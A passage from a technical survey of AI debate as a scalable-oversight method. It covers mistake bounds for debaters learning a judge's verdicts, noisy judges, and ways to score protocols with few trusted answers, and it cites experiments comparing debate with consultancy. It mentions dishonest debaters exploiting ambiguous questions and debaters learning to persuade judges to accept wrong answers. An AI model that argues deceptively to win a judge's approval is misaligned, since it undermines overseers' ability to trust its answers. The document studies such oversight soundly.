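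Take a path q from the first node to the end of the tree. Let H_q be the set of answer functions h that belong to the verifiers still possible at the end of q. Let m(h, q) be the number of rounds on q in which the proposed answer differs from h. Then

depth of tree 𝒯 = min over paths q of [max over h in H_q of m(h, q)],

and the debate learning dimension, DLdim(V, n), is the greatest depth of any debate tree for V. The minimum is there because the debaters' moves select the path. The maximum is there because the environment can then choose the answer function that makes the most of their answers wrong, as long as it fits the verdicts.

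The dimension equals the best mistake bound that deterministic cooperative debaters can achieve. For the lower bound, suppose the environment follows a tree of depth d. Whatever path the debaters take, some answer function that fits all the verdicts disagrees with at least d of their answers. Since the debaters are deterministic, the environment can predict their moves and choose the corresponding verifier as v\* before the first round.

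To achieve the bound, the debaters calculate before each round, for every possible move, the largest total number of mistakes, past and future, that the environment could still force. They choose the move with the smallest total. This total starts at no more than d and never rises, because if every available move led to a higher total, the environment could have joined its plans for those moves into a deeper tree. The debaters therefore make at most d mistakes.

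The total has to include past mistakes because the debaters do not know how many they have made. In the one-question example, a first verdict of 0 leaves both answers possible. The Proposer's first answer was 0, and the debaters learn only in the next round whether it was a mistake. So they have to keep a separate count of mistakes for each answer function that is still possible.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the true answer after each round, so no such record is necessary. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes Nick Littlestone's 1988 result that the best deterministic mistake bound equals the Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of questions for which every sequence of answers fits some function in the class. If the learner always predicts the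 answer that would leave the set of remaining functions with the larger dimension, each mistake lowers that dimension by at least one.

Debaters that see only verdicts can make many more mistakes than a learner who sees the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct a class with one question and 4d possible arguments. Either the verdict is always 0, or exactly one of the arguments makes the verdict 1 when either debater uses it. For d = 3, the debaters can test two of the 12 arguments in each round, so testing them all takes six rounds. If they alternate between the two answers, they make three mistakes, while a learner who saw the true answer would make at most one. Adding arguments can make the dimension of this single yes-or-no question arbitrarily large.

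The proof that debaters cannot do better than the dimension also covers deterministic debaters who oppose each other. The algorithm that achieves this limit is far too slow for real arguments. With one 200-token argument per side and a vocabulary of 50,000, each node has 2 × 50,000⁴⁰⁰ branches, a number with 1,880 digits. The theorem therefore measures how much debaters with unlimited computing time could learn from verdicts. Lechner and colleagues calculate the dimension only for small invented classes, so its value for a human judge or a language model is not yet known.

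### Losing debates and giving wrong answers

Debate normally sets the two sides against each other. The Proposer loses a round if the verdict differs from its answer, and otherwise the Responder loses. Earlier theorists asked each debater to minimise its losses. That works when both debaters know the verifier, because the Proposer does best by giving the true answer with arguments that nobody can refute. Lechner and colleagues show that this approach can fail when the debaters must learn the verifier.

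They measure a debater by its worst-case losses over all opponents and environments. The Responder's worst case is always T losses in T rounds, because the Proposer might give the true answer with an irrefutable argument every time. All strategies for the Responder are therefore equally good by this measure, including always arguing for the Proposer's answer.

Suppose the Responder does this in the one-question example. The Proposer starts with one of the four combinations of answer and argument, chosen at random, keeps it while it wins, and switches to an untried one when it loses. With probability 1/4, it starts with the wrong answer and the argument that is not decisive. The judge follows the Responder, who agrees with the Proposer, so the Proposer wins every round with the wrong answer. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4. It is about T/3, because the Proposer can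 also reach this combination after losing once.

Lechner and colleagues propose that debaters minimise regret instead. A round is irrefutable if the Proposer gives the true answer and its arguments win whatever the Responder says. The Responder's regret is its number of losses minus U, the number of irrefutable rounds. A Proposer that knows the verifier never has to lose, so the Proposer's regret is its number of losses.

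A Responder that always argues against the Proposer's answer has no regret in the example, since it loses only irrefutable rounds. The Proposer now loses with every combination except the right one. On average it tries 1.5 wrong combinations before the right one, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. The expected number is exactly 1, because one of the three wrong combinations has the right answer and loses only because of its argument, so it doesn't count as a mistake.

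| Responder's strategy | Rounds the Proposer loses, on average | Wrong answers in 1,000 rounds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the Proposer's answer | 0.25 | about 333 |
| Argues against the Proposer's answer | 1.5 | 1 |

The general result is that the number of mistakes M is at most the sum of the two regrets. There are no mistakes in irrefutable rounds, so M ≤ T − U. Exactly one debater loses each round, so T equals the Proposer's losses plus the Responder's losses. Substituting this gives

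M ≤ (Proposer's losses) + (Responder's losses − U).

For example, suppose the Proposer loses 30 of 1,000 rounds and the Responder loses 970, of which 950 were irrefutable. Their regrets are 30 and 20, so the Proposer gave at most 50 wrong answers. A team could not calculate this from wins and losses alone, because it would also need to know which rounds were irrefutable.

The failure in the example depends on a Responder that no sensible training process would produce. If training rewarded the Responder for winning, it would soon learn to disagree more, because disagreeing wins more often. When each side makes only one argument, U depends only on what the Proposer does, so each extra win against the same moves lowers the Responder's losses and its regret by the same amount. The example is therefore a good reason not to define a successful Responder by its worst-case losses, but it does not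 show that rewarding debaters for winning is a mistake.

### Debate as one large game

The bound is useful only if debaters can achieve low regret when there are too many possible arguments to list. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to do this in a simpler setting. Two players play the same game for T rounds. Each has N possible arguments, and a fixed table gives the payoff for every pair, so the debaters are in effect arguing about the same question in every round. A player's external regret is how much more it would have earned by using the single best argument in every round. In a zero-sum game, if the average regret of both players falls to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy.

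A player cannot read a table with a row for each of the N possible texts, so Chen and colleagues let it call an oracle that finds the best argument against everything the opponent has played so far. In practice, a language model would serve as the oracle. An earlier lower bound shows that efficient algorithms with an exact oracle can still have regret of order √N. But Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, in which the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, has expected regret of O(√(T ln N)) over T rounds. With 200-token arguments and constants set to one, the average regret falls to 0.05 after about 866,000 rounds.

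*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) adds the assumption that only r of the N strategies are good. Every strategy in this hidden set must have a higher payoff than every strategy outside it, whatever the opponent does. They suggest thinking of the set as all grammatically correct sentences. Their algorithm gradually discovers good strategies and achieves a swap regret of O(√(Tr³ log r)), which does not depend on N. Swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by consistently replacing each of its arguments with the best substitute for it.

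Because of the factor r³, this takes a very large number of rounds unless the hidden set is tiny. With constants set to one, reaching an average swap regret of 0.05 takes about 920,000 rounds for r = 10 and 1.8 billion for r = 100, and there are far more than 100 grammatical sentences. Low swap regret is mainly useful in games where the players' interests are not directly opposed. In a zero-sum debate, low external regret is enough, and Chen and colleagues had already achieved that.

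They also tried adding noise to real debates on 100 of the easier questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the story. After each of up to five rounds, the judge gave the debaters its probability for each answer. The researchers added noise to these probabilities, to the debaters' choice of words, or to both. With both kinds of noise, the judge chose the right answer significantly more often than without noise (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested three versions and the result would not be significant after correcting for that. The models also did not learn from one question to the next.

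In both papers, the debaters do not need to learn which arguments the judge rewards, because the oracle already has this information. Both papers also assume that the equilibrium answer is correct. In Lechner and colleagues' model, each round can bring a new task with its own table of verdicts, and the debaters see only one entry in that table.

### Whether debaters learn faster by cooperating

Low regret does not always lead to few mistakes. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, the tasks are the positive integers plus a special task e. The true answer is 0 for every integer and an unknown b for e. On e, the judge returns b whatever the debaters argue. On an integer x, the judge returns 0 if the Proposer makes the one argument, s(x), that convinces it for that integer, or if the Responder argues 0, and returns 1 otherwise. There is no pattern in s(x), so the debaters cannot predict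 it for a new integer.

If the environment keeps posing new numbers, the Proposer can only guess s(x), and a Responder that argues 1 beats it half the time. Every Proposer therefore has a worst-case regret of at least T/2. A Proposer that answers 0 on every number but guesses at random whenever e comes up loses at most half its rounds on average, so its worst-case regret is the best possible. But if e comes up in every round, it makes T/2 mistakes on average. Cooperative debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer 0 on every number and repeat the judge's first verdict on e from then on.

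Lechner and colleagues' claim that "learning is impossible" for adversarial debaters in this case is stronger than what they prove. The Proposer in the example does badly because it ignores a verdict that has already revealed the answer. If it guessed only the first time it saw e and then repeated the verdict, its worst-case regret would still be T/2, but it would make at most one mistake against the same opponent. The example shows that optimal worst-case regret does not guarantee learning, but opposed debaters can learn this class as well as cooperative ones.

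Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating agents might be promising. In their model, cooperative debaters both aim to give as few wrong answers as possible. However, neither the debaters nor their trainers can see which answers are wrong during training, so the reward has to depend on something else. Suppose both debaters receive a reward whenever the judge accepts the Proposer's answer. In the one-question example, the Responder would then do best to always agree with the Proposer, a strategy that led to about 333 wrong answers in 1,000 rounds. The cooperative strategy that finds the truth requires the Responder to argue against the Proposer's answer in some rounds and so lose the reward.

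Cooperation therefore works only if the debaters are already trying to find the true answer, which scalable oversight is not supposed to assume. Irving and colleagues set the debaters against each other to give each an incentive to expose the other's false claims. Jiang and colleagues' collaborative protocol also gives up some of that protection. The cooperative mistake bound is still a useful benchmark, because if honest debaters with unlimited time would have to make many mistakes to learn what a judge accepts, deterministic adversarial debaters cannot guarantee fewer.

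### When some verdicts are wrong

Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge that can err. In up to k rounds, the environment may return either verdict, regardless of v\*. They prove that for every d there is a class of dimension d on which any learner makes at least a constant times kd mistakes.

The proof uses the class with one question and 4d arguments. The environment changes the first k verdicts of 1 to 0, so the debaters have to try each argument k + 1 times to rule it out. For d = 3 and k = 10, they have to test 12 arguments 11 times each, which takes 66 rounds at two arguments per round. After 65 rounds, both answers still fit all the verdicts, and deterministic debaters have given one of the two at most 32 times. If that answer is the true one, they have made at least 33 mistakes, compared with three if there had been no wrong verdicts.

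Lechner and colleagues also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. It works for any class of finite dimension d, but the debaters have to cooperate, choose at random, and know k. They run 4k copies of the look-ahead algorithm. In each round, the Proposer gives the answer that most copies give. One copy, chosen at random, decides the arguments, and only that copy receives the verdict. A wrong verdict can therefore affect only one copy, so at least 3k copies remain reliable. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those are reliable. The chosen copy is then both reliable and wrong with probability at least 1/4. Each copy can be chosen while reliable and wrong at most d times, so this happens at most 4kd times across all the copies. The majority is therefore wrong at most 16kd times on average.

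For d = 3 and 10 wrong verdicts in 1,000 rounds, the limit is 480 mistakes, barely better than the roughly 500 expected from guessing. A longer run does not help if the rate of wrong verdicts stays the same. The guarantee is better than guessing only if that rate is below 1/(32d), or about 1 per cent for d = 3. Judges in published debate experiments make errors much more often than that, although some of their errors come from poor arguments and would not count as wrong verdicts here.

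Ordinary online learning is much less sensitive. Filmus and colleagues prove that if the best function in a class of Littlestone dimension d disagrees with k of the labels, the best expected number of mistakes is k + Θ(√(kd) + d). They also quote an earlier bound for a learner who follows the advice of n experts, the best of whom is wrong at most k times:

k + (log₂ n)/2 + √(k ln n).

Eight experts give a Littlestone dimension of at most 3. With k = 10, the bound is about 16 disagreements with the labels, including the wrong labels. Measured against the true answers, the learner could make up to 10 more mistakes, or about 26 in total. The debaters' limit of 480 may be too pessimistic, but they do face a disadvantage. A true label helps the learner whatever it predicted, whereas a verdict is informative only if the debaters have made the right arguments, and a wrong verdict can keep them from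 noticing that they have.

The damage also depends on when the wrong verdicts occur. In a third class from Lechner and colleagues, all tasks have the same answer, but on each task one of the four possible pairs of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Deterministic debaters cannot learn this class, because the environment can always make that pair the one they are about to use, so the class has infinite debate learning dimension. But debaters that choose their arguments at random get the right verdict three quarters of the time. If they answer with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the run.

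Suppose the judge also slips at random and returns the wrong verdict regardless of the arguments. If it slips in a third of rounds, the chance of a right verdict falls to one half, so the verdicts contain no information about the answer and the debaters make mistakes half the time. If it slips in 20 per cent of rounds, 60 per cent of verdicts are right, and the majority method makes only about 12.5 mistakes on average, however long the run. Debaters can average out random slips like these, but not slips that always hide the decisive argument.

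### From a mistake bound to an error rate

A mistake bound limits the number of wrong answers over a whole run, but a team usually wants to know how often the trained debaters will be wrong on a new task. Lechner and colleagues do not calculate this rate, but one can do so with a standard argument when the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. Hsu (2017) sets out the argument in *Batch learning via online prediction* and credits it to Helmbold and Warmuth. To apply it to debate, the team plans T rounds, picks one at random, and uses the debaters as they stand just before that round.

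The debaters at the start of round t have learned only from earlier tasks, so task t is as new to them as any future task. Their expected error on a future task is therefore the chance that they make a mistake in round t. Averaging over all T rounds gives

expected error = (expected number of mistakes in T rounds) / T ≤ M/T,

where M is the mistake bound. For d = 3 and T = 1,000, the expected error is at most 0.3 per cent. To reach an expected error of ε, the team needs d/ε rounds, or 60 for ε = 0.05. This takes no trusted answers, but it does take a judge who never slips and cooperative debaters who can carry out the look-ahead algorithm. With 10 wrong verdicts in 1,000 rounds, the limit on expected error rises to 48 per cent.

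The random choice of round might land on debaters that happen to be bad. With an expected error of 0.3 per cent, there is at most a one in ten chance that the selected debaters have an error above 3 per cent. The team can get a firmer guarantee by storing the debaters from every round and picking a stored version at random for each new task. Hsu shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of such a mixture is at most

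(number of mistakes in the run)/T + √(ln(1/δ) / (2T)).

For three mistakes in 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is about 4.2 per cent. The team can use the mistake bound in this formula without checking any answers. If it doubts the bound and counts the mistakes instead, it needs trusted answers for all 1,000 tasks.

Other ways of choosing one stored version also need trusted answers. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) describes a method that Littlestone published in 1989, which keeps every intermediate version and uses held-out data to select one. The "longest survivor" technique selects the version that went longest without a mistake, but debaters who see only verdicts cannot tell which one that was. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile prove high-probability bounds for any online algorithm, using its measured performance on the data, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning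 Algorithms*. A majority vote of all the stored versions needs no trusted answers, and Hsu notes that its error is at most twice that of the random mixture.

The team could also let the debaters keep learning after training, since the judge still gives verdicts then. The mistake bound would then cover training and use together, even if the tasks change, as long as V still contains the judge and the judge's verdicts are right. With d = 3, cooperative debaters would give at most three wrong answers in total, though these could be on the most important tasks.

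## Scoring protocols when trusted answers are scarce

Debaters can learn from a judge's verdicts alone, but a team needs trusted answers to measure how often those verdicts are right. Choosing from the earlier list of fifty protocols took 1,521 trusted answers. An expert may need a whole day to provide one, while a language model can write thousands of new tasks in that time.

The code-quality test set in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) had 54 items. Human experts scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. With 15 trusted answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 35 points on a single protocol's accuracy. With 54 the margin would be 18 points, but only if the model's labels were as good as the experts'. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on business decisions, notes that an organisation that loses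 access to its experts cannot score newer models without repeating the whole study.

### Errors in the answer key

Random errors in the answer key mostly mean that the team needs more tasks. Suppose the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong on a fraction e of them, and these errors are unrelated to the protocol's mistakes. A protocol with true accuracy A then has a measured accuracy of

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A.

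The better protocol still scores higher on average, but the difference between two protocols shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. With e = 0.1, a five-point difference becomes a four-point one, and detecting it takes about 970 shared tasks instead of 620.

A less accurate protocol can score higher if its mistakes match those in the answer key. Suppose a language model wrote the key and got 10 per cent of the questions wrong. Protocol Q uses the same model as its judge and repeats all of these mistakes. Q's true accuracy is 75 per cent, but it scores 85 per cent because those mistakes match the key. Protocol P is right on 80 per cent of questions, but its mistakes are unrelated to the key's, so it scores 74 per cent. The team therefore picks Q, and a larger sample would make it more confident in that choice.

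According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations that use a model as judge either treat its outputs as the truth or apply rough corrections. The paper instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest correction of this kind, the judge passes a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, so

A = (pass rate − f) / (t − f).

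If t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a pass rate of 72 per cent implies a true accuracy of 70 per cent. But the team needs trusted answers to measure t and f, and f can differ between protocols because debaters who have learned to persuade the judge will get it to pass more wrong answers. The team may therefore have to measure the rates separately for each protocol.

*REALM* (2026) addresses a related problem in training, where labels come from several annotators and the true answers are unavailable. It gives each annotator an expertise level, the probability that their label is right. Comparing annotators can expose one who often disagrees with the rest, but not a mistake they all make.

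### Ruling an answer out

On some tasks no single expert knows the right answer. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a system's accuracy from judgments like this.

The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and a specialist for each option. For every question, the team picks one specialist at random and asks whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out that option.

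Let A be the system's accuracy and q the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. When the system is right, it never picks that option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. Therefore

q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

If a system picks the ruled-out option on 10 per cent of four-option questions, its accuracy is 70 per cent. With only two options, ruling one out reveals the answer, so the method is useful for debates over three or more answers.

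The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this, but letting experts choose what to rule out would not. Suppose a system is 70 per cent accurate and picks the most tempting wrong option whenever it errs. If experts always rule out that option, q is 0.3 and the estimated accuracy is 10 per cent. If they rule out only absurd options that the system never picks, the estimate is 100 per cent.

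A ruled-out option contains less information than a right answer. With n labels of each kind, the variances of the estimated accuracy are

(1 − A)(A + K − 2)/n for ruled-out options, and A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels.

One ordinary label is worth 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.7, that is about 3.9 for four options and 12.4 for ten. Yin and colleagues also tested a model that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries with an accuracy of about 20 per cent, where the ratio is about 70.

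They give two finite-sample bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

(K − 1)√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true accuracy. This is Hoeffding's margin multiplied by K − 1, so the number of labels grows by a factor of (K − 1)². For four options, a five-point margin and δ = 0.05, a single protocol needs 6,640 labels instead of 738. Choosing from fifty protocols takes about 13,700 instead of 1,521. The other bound uses the measured rate q̂:

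(K − 1) × [√(2q̂(1 − q̂) ln(4/δ)/(n − 1)) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1))].

At q̂ = 0.1 it reduces the 6,640 to about 4,000. The theorem lets the team use the smaller margin, but the proof establishes each margin separately, so a team that chooses between them after seeing the data should use δ/2 in each.

Random questioning also produces some ordinary labels. A team that asks about 1,000 four-option questions can expect about 250 yeses and 750 noes. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance. At an accuracy of 70 per cent, the combined estimate is as precise as one from 444 ordinary labels. Their tighter bound for the combined estimate holds only if the team fixes the weight beforehand, while a looser one also covers weights calculated from the same labels.

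To score a single system, the team would do better to ask the specialist responsible for the option the system chose. That specialist's yes or no shows whether the system was right, so 1,000 questions would give 1,000 ordinary scores. But labels from random questioning do not depend on any system's answers, so one set can score all fifty protocols and any the team thinks of later.

Specialists' mistakes have a larger effect when there are many options. If a fraction e of their "no" judgements rule out the right answer at random, the estimated accuracy on questions with K options becomes e + (1 − Ke)A, where A is the true accuracy. With e = 0.02, a system that is 70 per cent accurate appears to be 66 per cent accurate on four-option questions and 58 per cent accurate on ten-option questions.

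Yin and colleagues simulated the labels from known answers instead of asking specialists. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions, the language model GPT-5-nano had an accuracy of 78.0 per cent across the full set. Estimates from 300 ordinary labels averaged 78.3 per cent with a standard error of 2.4 points, and estimates from 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0 per cent with a standard error of 8.0 points. Adding 2,700 ruled-out options to the 300 ordinary labels reduced the standard error to 1.8 points. The results agree well with the formulas, but they do not show how reliably real specialists can rule answers out.

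### Designing workflows from ruled-out answers

Yin and colleagues also used these scores, instead of ordinary accuracy, to guide two workflow-search programs, ADAS and AFlow. The programs searched using 88 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 120 mathematics problems and 120 medical abstracts to classify by disease. They then tested the best workflows on 458 new science questions and 800 new items from each of the other two sets. They report that the workflows beat hand-designed ones, including a debate between language models, on all three tests. In ADAS's best workflow for the medical abstracts, a model lists the medical principles in the abstract, then uses the list to choose a disease. The researchers did not compare these results with searches that used ordinary labels, so it is unclear how much the weaker labels reduced the gains.

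Each program ran with two versions of the score: the rate at which a workflow avoided the ruled-out option, and the accuracy calculated from that rate. For ADAS, using the rate led to higher test accuracy on GPQA (47.2 per cent against 42.4) but lower on the medical abstracts (61.6 against 67.8). Yin and colleagues attribute this to noise, because converting the rate to an accuracy multiplies its variance by (K − 1)². But the conversion also multiplies the differences between workflows by K − 1, so both versions rank the workflows in the same order on the same labels. The gaps are more likely to come from chance in the searches or from how the programs respond to the size of a score.

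The comparison with hand-designed workflows also somewhat favours the search programs, because Yin and colleagues report the better of the two versions. With one ruled-out option for each of 88 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 47 per cent would be about 12 points, so such a search could easily select a workflow by luck.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones

A team that trains a judge can spend its labelling budget on a few expert labels or many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no versions of standard language benchmarks. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, since they had in mind tasks where a good label costs far more. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. A larger one, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak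 labels and then on correct ones.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With a very small budget, even spending everything on weak labels does not buy enough of them, so correct labels are a poor use of money. With a mid-sized budget, the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, and correct labels become worth their price. In the best mixture at $257, roughly half the money went to each kind. In the best mixture at $1,025, 30 per cent of the labels were weak, but they took up only about 4 per cent of the budget.

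Putting two labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same cost, and the examples could be weakly labelled. At $257, asking for correct labels on the questions where the model was least certain gave 79 per cent accuracy instead of 77, but this difference was within the variation between runs.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a yes-or-no version of the MMLU exam questions, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 elicited most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92 per cent accuracy with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, though differences in the training method may explain part of this. Mallen and Belrose argue that a few dozen examples can be enough because the model already contains the knowledge and training only has to get it to report the answers. Their label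 counts leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that wrote the weak labels. A team short of trusted answers would not have those 8,000. They also did not test accuracies above 99 per cent, where correct labels on unusual cases might matter more.

### Choosing which supervisor to learn from

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that choosing the most accurate of several judges or protocols to supply weak labels does not necessarily produce the best student, meaning the model that trains on those labels.

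Error here is the average squared distance from the true value. In the main case, the student fits the supervisor's labels as closely as it can using a limited set of patterns. It copies the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest. Suppose one judge overrates long arguments and another overrates arguments that quote a source. A student whose inputs include length but nothing related to quotation will learn the first judge's bias but not the second's.

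Let a be the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can copy, b the part it cannot copy, and c the error the student would have even with perfect labels. Then

supervisor's error = a + b, and student's error = a + c.

Li and Cai compare two cases with c = 2 in which the supervisors' average error is 5. If a = 1 and b = 4, the student's error is 3. If a = 4 and b = 1, it is 6. A supervisor with a = 1 and b = 6 would have an error of 7, but its student's error would still be 3.

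Even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal which supervisor to use. In another of their examples, u, z and v are independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. One supervisor's label is 2u + z + v and the other's is −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative. If it is u/2 + v, the first student's error is 4.25 and the second's is 8.25. If it is the negative, these figures swap. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are the same in both cases, so a team without trusted labels can only guess which supervisor is better.

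A few trusted labels are usually enough to tell the two cases apart because the team needs to estimate only one number, the average of the true value multiplied by u, which is 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The product varies from task to task, so the team has to average it over several tasks. With 11 exact labels, the average has the wrong sign only about 3 per cent of the time.

As in the comparison of two protocols, the number of labels grows as the inverse square of the margin γ, which is the distance between the average and the point where the decision would change. Li and Cai prove that deciding whether a student will beat its own supervisor takes a number of trusted labels proportional to σ²γ⁻² ln(1/δ), where σ is the standard deviation of a single product, and that no method can improve on this rate in general.

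Adding supervisors increases the number of labels needed much more slowly. In simulations with a margin of 0.25 and a 10 per cent chance that any decision was wrong, the number rose from 175 labels for two unrelated decisions to 749 labels for 256 unrelated decisions. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown number, about 100 to 110 labels were enough however many supervisors there were.

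A team can also mix the supervisors' labels and use trusted labels to set the weights. The student's error then exceeds that of the best mixture by about σ²d/n, where σ² is now the noise in the trusted labels and d measures how many independent differences between the candidate students remain unresolved. d is at most one less than the number of supervisors. In simulations with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the excess was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times σ²/n. The excess falls as 1/n because, near the best mixture, a small mistake in the weights raises the squared error only in proportion to the square of that mistake.

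Li and Cai find that weak supervisors are most useful when trusted labels are few compared with the complexity of what the student has to learn. Mallen and Belrose's results fit this pattern, since the best mixture no longer included weak labels as the budget grew.

All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one, they ranked ten supervisors by their own accuracy and by how well their students did. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed in random directions, and 0.34 when students could copy most of some supervisors' errors and little of others'. How often the rankings diverge in practice is unknown. The theory also assumes a linear student, meaning that training on a mixture of several sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set separately. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model does not have this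 property.

A team that plans to train a model on debate verdicts therefore cannot rely on the verdicts' accuracy alone. It could train one student on each protocol's verdicts and compare the students on tasks with trusted answers. This takes about as many trusted answers as comparing the protocols themselves, plus a training run for each protocol.

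## Whether debate's benefit carries over to other kinds of task

The sample-size formulas do not apply when a team tests a protocol on one kind of task and uses it on another. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that test the same protocol on several kinds of task, such as different datasets or subjects.

### Nine tasks in 2024

The early evidence for debate came mostly from reading comprehension. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a study in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters, and notes that the study covered only that domain. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks.

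In three of the tasks, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. These tasks use the QuALITY stories, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) for which the debaters also see an expert's explanation of the right answer. In the five "closed" tasks, the debaters and the judge have the same information. These are GPQA without the explanations, the MMLU exam questions, questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and logic puzzles (PrOntoQA). The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge can also see.

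Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone, and here the result depended on access to the text. When only the debaters could read it, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. Every judge did better still when it could read the text itself. On the closed tasks there was little sign of a benefit:

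| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

A p-value of 0.037 is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the four judges tested. The difference on the image task was also not significant (p = 0.11).

Debate therefore helped when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had. A team can check this condition on a new family of tasks without trusted answers, since it knows what the judge can read. But people supervising very capable AI systems will often have all the relevant documents and lack the skill to interpret them, as in the closed tasks. The arguments may also have contributed little to the benefit on the reading tasks. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier QuALITY results from Khan and colleagues,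 in which judges did better with the debaters' verified quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments.

They also read 24 debates on closed tasks in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 errors were logical mistakes by the judge, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. On TruthfulQA, half the errors involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour. More persuasive debaters would not necessarily fix either problem.

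When the consultant or one of the debaters could choose its own side, it chose correctly on 88 per cent of questions with a hidden text, 84 per cent of closed questions and 71 per cent of image questions. The judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong choices under consultancy. It was much better at rejecting wrong choices under debate than under consultancy, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

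Overall accuracy can hide this advantage. Suppose the model chooses correctly 84 per cent of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is 84 per cent accurate and catches no mistakes. A judge who accepts 90 per cent of its correct choices and rejects half of its wrong ones is also about 84 per cent accurate.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore think that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of a protocol. Their 2025 benchmark uses the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each two-answer question, telling the system to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let p_true be the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the system argues for it, and p_false the probability that the judge gives the false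 answer when the system argues for that. Then

agent score difference = ln p_true − ln p_false.

If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.

A judge who believes whatever the system argues assigns probability 1 to its answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so the difference is zero and the system gains nothing by being honest. Yet this judge could be very accurate, because current models usually choose to defend the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on more than 90 per cent of a sample of GSM8K problems. Blind trust would therefore look like an excellent protocol if it were measured by judge accuracy. The two measures agree for a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, since the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is honest.

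The benchmark's first experiment used 100 GSM8K problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The five agents were two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. The scores below use a squared-error version of the measure, which runs from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
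| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

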